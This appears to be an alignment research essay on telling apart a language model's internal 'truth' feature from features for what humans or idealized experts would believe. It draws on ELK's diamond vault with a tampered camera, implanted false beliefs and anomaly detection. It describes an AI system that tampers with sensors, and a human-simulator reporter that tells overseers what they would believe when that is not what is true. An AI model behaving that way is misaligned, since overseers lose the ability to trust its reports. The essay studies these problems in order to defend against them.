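Learning that blood type doesn't influence personality can't teach a model about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general. It may have made the model answer as a reliable source would. A less interesting possibility is that the model learned to say "no", which the paper notes is often the correct answer on this benchmark. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

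In their arithmetic experiment, they controlled the training data. They invented operators, gave each two possible meanings, and picked one meaning at random to be the true one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. Simulated agents then produced equations. In one version of the data, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators.

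Small networks trained on the first version learned to treat truthfulness as a general trait. When a mostly truthful agent used an operator it had not used in training, the network predicted answers that fit the operator's true meaning. Networks trained on the second version showed no clear pattern, and even predicted false answers from the most truthful agent. In a network trained on the first version, probes could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever agent was writing. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one based on the agent.

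This supports the idea that a network can learn a feature for a type of reliable source. It can't show that the feature represents truth rather than what reliable sources believe, because the two are the same in this artificial world. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, and the network could learn them as a group because the same agents used them consistently.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues tested whether a network needs clues such as style to separate true statements from false ones. The paired statements in their toy setting contained no such clues. The networks memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, but learned to separate accurate examples from corrupted ones only after about 7,500. So a network can learn a truth-like feature without recognizing any particular kind of writer, which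 weakens the case that such a feature must represent a persona.

The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this type count an event as false when the text presents it as not having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did *not* resign would count. A test on Llama-3-8B gives better support. When a question about which language somebody speaks followed two false sentences instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer was lower by a factor of about 4.5.

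Even so, Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim to have found a feature that tracks truth rather than consensus. In their toy setting, the true answer is the most frequent one in the training data, and they describe what counts as true in real models as consistency with the majority of training examples. Such a feature could mark the myth about the Great Wall as true if most of the text about the wall repeats it. Nearly all the statements they tested were simple facts on which the majority is right, so the experiments don't show which of the two the feature tracks.

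In online discussions of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader argued for a stronger conclusion. On this view, a base model, which is trained only to predict text, learns to simulate the people who write it and has no hidden knowledge of its own to find. The closest thing to such knowledge would be an average of human opinion on each question, which the model computes around its middle layers and then adjusts for the particular writer. A researcher who ran the speaker test would choose this average and mistake it for truth.

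The argument seems too strong, because people write down outcomes as well as opinions. A match report gives the final score, and a table of measurements contains results that surprised the person who took them. A model that predicts such text well has to represent the world to some extent, and Burns imagined a future model that could predict news articles from their dates. Later training can also reward correct answers to mathematical problems, whatever people believe the answers to be. But most text about contested questions consists of opinions, so the argument may hold for some subjects and fail for others.

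Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was less worried about rival features when he discussed the CCS results with Burns. He argued that if a model represents truth so simply that a linear probe can read it, then reading it is much simpler than computing answers designed to look like the truth, and stricter consistency checks should easily rule out any less elaborate alternative. He thought truth would more likely than not stay simple to read for at least some time after models surpass people. But he found it less clear why a model that understands things humans don't would represent claims in human language so simply.

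This argument is good against a rival that the probe would have to calculate for itself, but weaker against one that the model has already calculated. Predicting what a careful, well-informed author will write next is a large part of predicting text, so a model could easily have a direction for what such an author would believe. A linear probe could read that direction as simply as it reads truth. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes that could read what a character in a story believed. A model might also use one feature for both truth and the author's beliefs, because that is simpler, until it has learned enough to distinguish them. In that case the speaker test would find the right feature in today's model, but a later model might have two separate features.

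### Are these really two candidates?

Some philosophers have identified truth with what ideal inquiry would accept. Charles Sanders Peirce, in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), defined truth as the opinion that all investigators are destined to agree on. Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), proposed that a statement is true if it would be rational to accept it under ideal conditions, a view he later gave up. If either was right, a feature that tracked the result of ideal inquiry would be a truth feature, and there would be no rival to remove. But the idealized informed human has a human mind and only the evidence that humans could gather, while Peirce's community of investigators can continue for as long as it takes. A proof with a trillion steps could be valid even though no person could follow it, and a model might find a real pattern in more data than anyone could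 study in a lifetime. On claims like these, the model's own estimate could be high while its estimate of what the idealized human would believe stays near 0.5.

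## What could separate truth from the idealized informed human

Changing the speaker can't separate truth from the idealized informed human's belief, so a researcher needs claims on which the two features differ. Some are claims only the model can settle, such as whether a trillion-step proof is valid. Others are claims on which all the evidence humans could gather is misleading, so the idealized human would be confidently wrong.

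In both cases the model must have an advantage over people. It might have evidence they lack, such as readings from a private sensor, or infer more from the same evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends a person the raw output of its laser scanner. The person receives the same data points as the drone's AI system but can't work out the shapes of nearby objects from them. A language model learns mostly from evidence people wrote down, so its advantage would have to come from better inference. Such disagreements may be rare in today's models, and a researcher may have to create them.

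### The vault with the tampered camera

The standard example of misleading evidence comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. An AI system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond, and the diamond's owner watches the vault through a camera. The system includes a predictor, a model that uses the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

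Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering in order to predict the footage correctly, but the footage doesn't reveal it. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

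- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal description of the vault into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
- The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief takes the diamond and the camera keeps showing it, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". The direct translator corresponds to the truth feature, and the human simulator to a fixed-believer feature.

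Christiano and colleagues then try to improve the labels, but the reporter can match better labels by simulating a better-informed human. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. A human operator exploits flaw 9, while a human observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates this observer makes errors, but one that simulates a person who checks all 100 flaws would match the labels. If AI assistants help people discover more flaws, the reporter can simulate someone who knows about those too. It is then simulating an idealized informed human, and it still fails if the system exploits a fact about transistors that even the best human understanding lacks.

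Friedl and colleagues prove two formal versions of this problem. If the person giving feedback makes mistakes that an AI system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will simulate that person instead of answering honestly. Training on perfect feedback may also produce such a simulator if the person would make mistakes outside training and the method has no preference between equally capable systems. Choosing a candidate by its labels alone has the same weakness. But the theorems concern methods that judge a system only by its behavior, so they don't rule out tests that compare activations.

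### Ask questions that people can't answer

Burns proposed a test that needs no labels. A researcher picks questions so hard that people have no opinion about them, but that a much more capable model can answer. A feature for human belief should then give about 0.5, while the truth feature should be close to 0 or 1. One simple measure is the average confidence over the hard questions:

$$C = \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\,|2p(c) - 1|$$

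Here $p(c)$ is the candidate's score for claim $c$, converted to a probability. A candidate that gives 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 on three hard claims has a $C$ of about 0.83, while one that gives 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 has a $C$ of about 0.07. The researcher should fit the candidates on easy claims only. Contrast-consistent search penalizes answers near 0.5, so training it on the hard claims could push even a human-belief feature's scores misleadingly close to 0 or 1.

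One reader of Burns's essay objected that a simulated human can be confidently wrong. A person watching the vault's camera thinks they have all the relevant information, so a feature for their belief would be near 1 even though the diamond is gone. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which they know people have no real opinion. The reader accepted that this might work.

Questions that nobody has investigated can help separate truth from what people believe now. They work less well for separating truth from what an idealized informed human would believe, because that human may have an opinion on them. Suppose the claim is that a newly designed molecule binds to a certain protein. Nobody has a view today, but a laboratory test would settle it. If the model assigns a 95% probability to the claim, it should also assign about a 95% probability that a person with the test result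 would believe it, so both features would indicate high confidence.

The researcher would therefore need questions that the model can answer but no human investigation could settle. Such questions would be hard to find, and nobody could check whether the model's confidence in its answers was justified.

A candidate that passes probably doesn't track what people currently believe. It could still track the beliefs of the idealized human, a simulated AI system or someone overconfident about everything. If every candidate stays near 0.5, the model may not have the answers.

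### Change the evidence and keep the facts fixed

Researchers could also use the vault in an experiment where the diamond stays in place and only the evidence about it changes. The table shows how three features should score the claim "The diamond is in the vault".

| Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Truth | Belief of someone watching the camera | Belief of the idealized human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
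| In the vault | The diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the vault | An empty pedestal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gone | The diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gone | An empty pedestal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher can score this in much the same way as the speaker test, with the footage in place of the speaker's opinion. Let $E$ be how much a candidate's score rises when the camera shows the diamond instead of an empty pedestal, averaged over the diamond's two locations. $E$ is 1 for the watcher's belief and 0 for truth. The stories about Noor and the oat milk already use this design.

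The idealized human also has an $E$ of 0, because this person could open the vault and look. To fool them, the thief would have to replace the diamond with a copy that no instrument could distinguish from the original and leave no other trace of the theft. The idealized human would then wrongly believe that the original diamond was still there, so in principle the test could remove this feature.

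But a language model learns about the theft from a text, and anyone who reads the text learns about it too. So a feature that represents a careful reader's conclusions would agree with truth no matter how well the thief hid the theft from the characters. Staging a real theft doesn't avoid this problem, because the researcher who stages it knows what happened. The more evidence the idealized human has, the fewer scenarios can mislead them, and none can if they also have the researcher's notes.

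*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also varies how well people can check a model. It conditions a language model on a range of oversight quality during training, to try to draw out what the model knows about an "ideal" evaluator when people later use it. This might produce better answers than training on one ordinary evaluator's judgments. But an ideal evaluator is very close to the idealized informed human, so getting the answers it would endorse wouldn't show that those answers track truth.

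A researcher can also change the facts while keeping the evidence fixed. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for solving the vault problem, describes two vaults with identical footage, one of which has lost its diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer for both and the direct translator doesn't, which suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could use the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick any state of the vault that fits the footage, so its answers would vary without tracking the diamond. Labeled pairs of vaults would reveal that the answers were wrong, but people can't label the pairs that matter most.

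Another proposal in the review is to look for sudden jumps in a model's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, so the direct translator should answer almost identically, but the human simulator suddenly changes its answer because the tenth theft is the first in which the camera doesn't record the screen going up. For an idealized human with the best possible camera, the jump would come only at a much faster attempt.

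The Alignment Research Center points out that the truth might also change abruptly. If the predictor stores its description of the world as sentences, inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly but greatly changes what they represent.

The order of the predictor's computations might also help. If a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, the predictor can represent the theft before it computes that the owner will notice the rip, so the truth should be readable earlier than the owner's belief. But Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody could find out. The predictor could then compute that the owner will suspect nothing before it computes whether the theft happens.

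If a candidate feature stays fixed when the evidence available to people in the scenario changes, it doesn't track those people's beliefs. It could still track either the truth or the beliefs of someone who knows everything in the text.

### Give the model knowledge that its "humans" lack

A researcher could instead teach a model a new claim and see which candidate changes to match it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims such as "cakes are typically baked at 450 °F". They had a language model write tens of thousands of documents that treated the claim as true, then fine-tuned another model on them. The truth feature should rise on a false claim that the model has come to accept.

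They trained a truth probe on the edited Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity.

Putting the claim in the prompt affected the probe similarly, but the prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, while the fine-tuned models usually defended it. A researcher should check that the model uses the claim and maintains it when challenged before treating a probe's response as evidence of a changed estimate.

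Slocum and colleagues also looked for a direction that didn't follow the implanted claims. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to match the real facts across those subjects and 20 others, leaving out one subject at a time. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but they missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five invented events dated before. So one model can contain a direction that follows an implanted claim and another that often doesn't.

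The second direction might track what people outside the synthetic documents believe, or a doubt the model still has. It might also respond to the style of the documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Nobody appears to have tested the first possibility.

For the idealized human, these experiments have a more basic problem. The documents include news articles and academic papers that treat the claim as established, so the model learns that the claim is true and that informed people believe it. Both features should rise. The researcher needs to vary the two separately:

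| The claim in the documents | Do the documents' experts believe it? | Truth feature | Informed-human feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | High | High |
| True | No | High | Low |
| False | Yes | Low | High |
| False | No | Low | Low |

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, come close to the format this would need. They fine-tuned four sets of copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about why people use AI assistants. Each set's documents described the same 1,625 situations but gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own goals or just finishing the task.

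The researchers fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. In each copy, that copy's own version of the users scored as more true than the other three. So a truth direction fitted beforehand can follow implanted knowledge. But the documents presented each motive as an established finding or took it for granted, so informed people in each version would believe it too. The study also had no separate candidate for human belief. It therefore covers only the first and last rows of the table, and doesn't show whether the direction tracks truth or informed belief.

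In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) offer a way to switch knowledge on and off without retraining the model each time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of claims, each document starting with its claim in a special tag. The model then tended to accept new claims they put in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims.

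They also converted the model's middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model's activations yielded many more of these terms when the tag contained a falsehood. The trained model treated a tagged falsehood much like a true claim. With such a model, a researcher could apply the same probe with and without a piece of knowledge, avoiding the rotation that fine-tuning can cause. However, the model's new beliefs held up less well under pressure than those of models trained on a single claim.

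Sutradhar and Roger measured belief by whether the model used the claim without citing the tag. They warn that this measure became harder to trust after they gave the model further training that rewarded the same behavior. Similarly, a researcher who trains a model until the preferred candidate follows the new fact can't use that result as evidence for the candidate.

A weaker model could play the human more realistically than the experts in a set of documents:

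1. Give the weaker model all the relevant documents and as much time as it can use.
2. Find questions that it still answers confidently and wrongly, but that people can answer.
3. Train the stronger model to predict the weaker one's conclusions, so that it probably has a feature for them.
4. Choose a candidate using only labels that the weaker model could have supplied.
5. Use the correct answers from step 2 to see whether the chosen candidate follows the facts or the weaker model's conclusions.

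This gets around the usual lack of labels, because people know more than the idealized believer does. If the chosen candidate follows the facts, the method can separate truth from the beliefs of at least one well-informed believer who makes mistakes. It might still fail with real humans, because the training in step 3 could create an unusually distinct feature for the weaker model's beliefs, and a feature for human belief learned from ordinary text might be much harder to tell apart from truth.

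### Wait for outcomes

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have an answer next year. A researcher can record each candidate's score for a forecast and later compare the scores with what happened. In this test, the idealized human's evidence needs a cutoff date, because if "all the evidence humans could gather" includes the result, this person is right about every forecast by definition.

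Suppose the truth feature gives 0.8 to each of a set of forecasts, the feature for the informed human gives 0.6, and 80% of the events happen. On average, each result favors the truth feature by

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.092$$

in log-likelihood. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so the researcher would need about 33 independent forecasts. Thirty-three questions about the same election wouldn't be enough, because one surprise could decide many of them.

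The forecasts must also be ones that an informed person would get wrong or be less sure about. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune as an example of a hidden fact that became observable. Astronomers had inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed it about one degree from there. That result would have done little to separate truth from informed belief, because the informed people were already right. A researcher could find more useful questions by asking a panel of experts for forecasts and keeping the questions on which the candidate disagrees with them.

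A candidate that repeatedly predicts outcomes more accurately than the experts is probably tracking more than expert opinion on that subject. It might still be tracking a better forecaster that the model simulates, such as a human who reasons more carefully than the panel from the same evidence. Some outcomes also never become visible. If the thief leaves a perfect copy of the diamond, the owner can open the vault a year later and record the wrong result.

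### An agent that differs from the model on one point

Farquhar and colleagues raise a harder objection. A model may represent the beliefs of an agent that agrees with it about everything except the claim in question, because it often helps to reason about a claim by imagining being wrong about it and working out what would follow. This agent doesn't have to be human, so even if the model knows more than any human, that doesn't help us distinguish the agent's beliefs from the model's own.

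One version of this rival is a feature that is always wrong about the claim the model is considering. It gives 0 to every truth and 1 to every falsehood, so its truth separation, $T$, is −1. Reversing its direction is enough to produce a perfect truth feature.

The troublesome version of the agent is wrong about one fixed topic and right about everything else. For example, it might have all the model's knowledge but always believe that nobody has tampered with the camera. If no labeled claim concerns tampering, the agent's $T$ equals the truth feature's. If one does, a single mistake among 20 true claims lowers $T$ by only 0.05, much less than the sampling error of about ±0.19 in the earlier example with 40 claims.

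| Test | What the near-identical agent's feature does | Does the test remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | It gives confident answers, including on the topic where it is wrong | No |
| Changed human evidence | It stays fixed, because the agent doesn't rely on the humans' evidence | No |
| Implanted knowledge | It follows new facts on every other topic | Only if the researcher implants facts about the right topic |
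| Outcomes | It makes the same forecasts as the model on every other topic | Only if questions about the right topic resolve |

Implanted knowledge works best here because the researcher chooses the topic. Researchers could train some copies of a model on events with tampering and others on events without it, then reject any candidate feature that never responds to the tampering. But they have to guess the right topic, and the result might not hold for kinds of tampering people haven't imagined.

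Burns suggested a way to recognize a simulated AI system that lies. A system that lies deliberately has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those of an honest system. This doesn't help with the near-identical agent, which believes what it says and so has no lies to keep track of.

The objection shows that such an agent is possible, but not that a model keeps a feature for it. A model would gain little from storing a separate direction for every topic it might be wrong about, and a temporary simulation may never produce a candidate feature that a probe can find across many prompts. Farquhar and colleagues themselves find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of simulated agents, but they couldn't think of a way to search for that difference.

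The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a strategy that doesn't require choosing between the candidates. The researcher starts with cases in which nobody has tampered with the camera and finds an explanation of why the predicted footage shows the diamond. They then check whether that explanation holds in a new case. If the footage shows the diamond because of a fake screen, the explanation should fail even though a person watching would notice nothing. This check doesn't require a feature for anyone's belief, but it would show only that something unusual had happened, so a new, harmless way of protecting the diamond might also trigger a warning.
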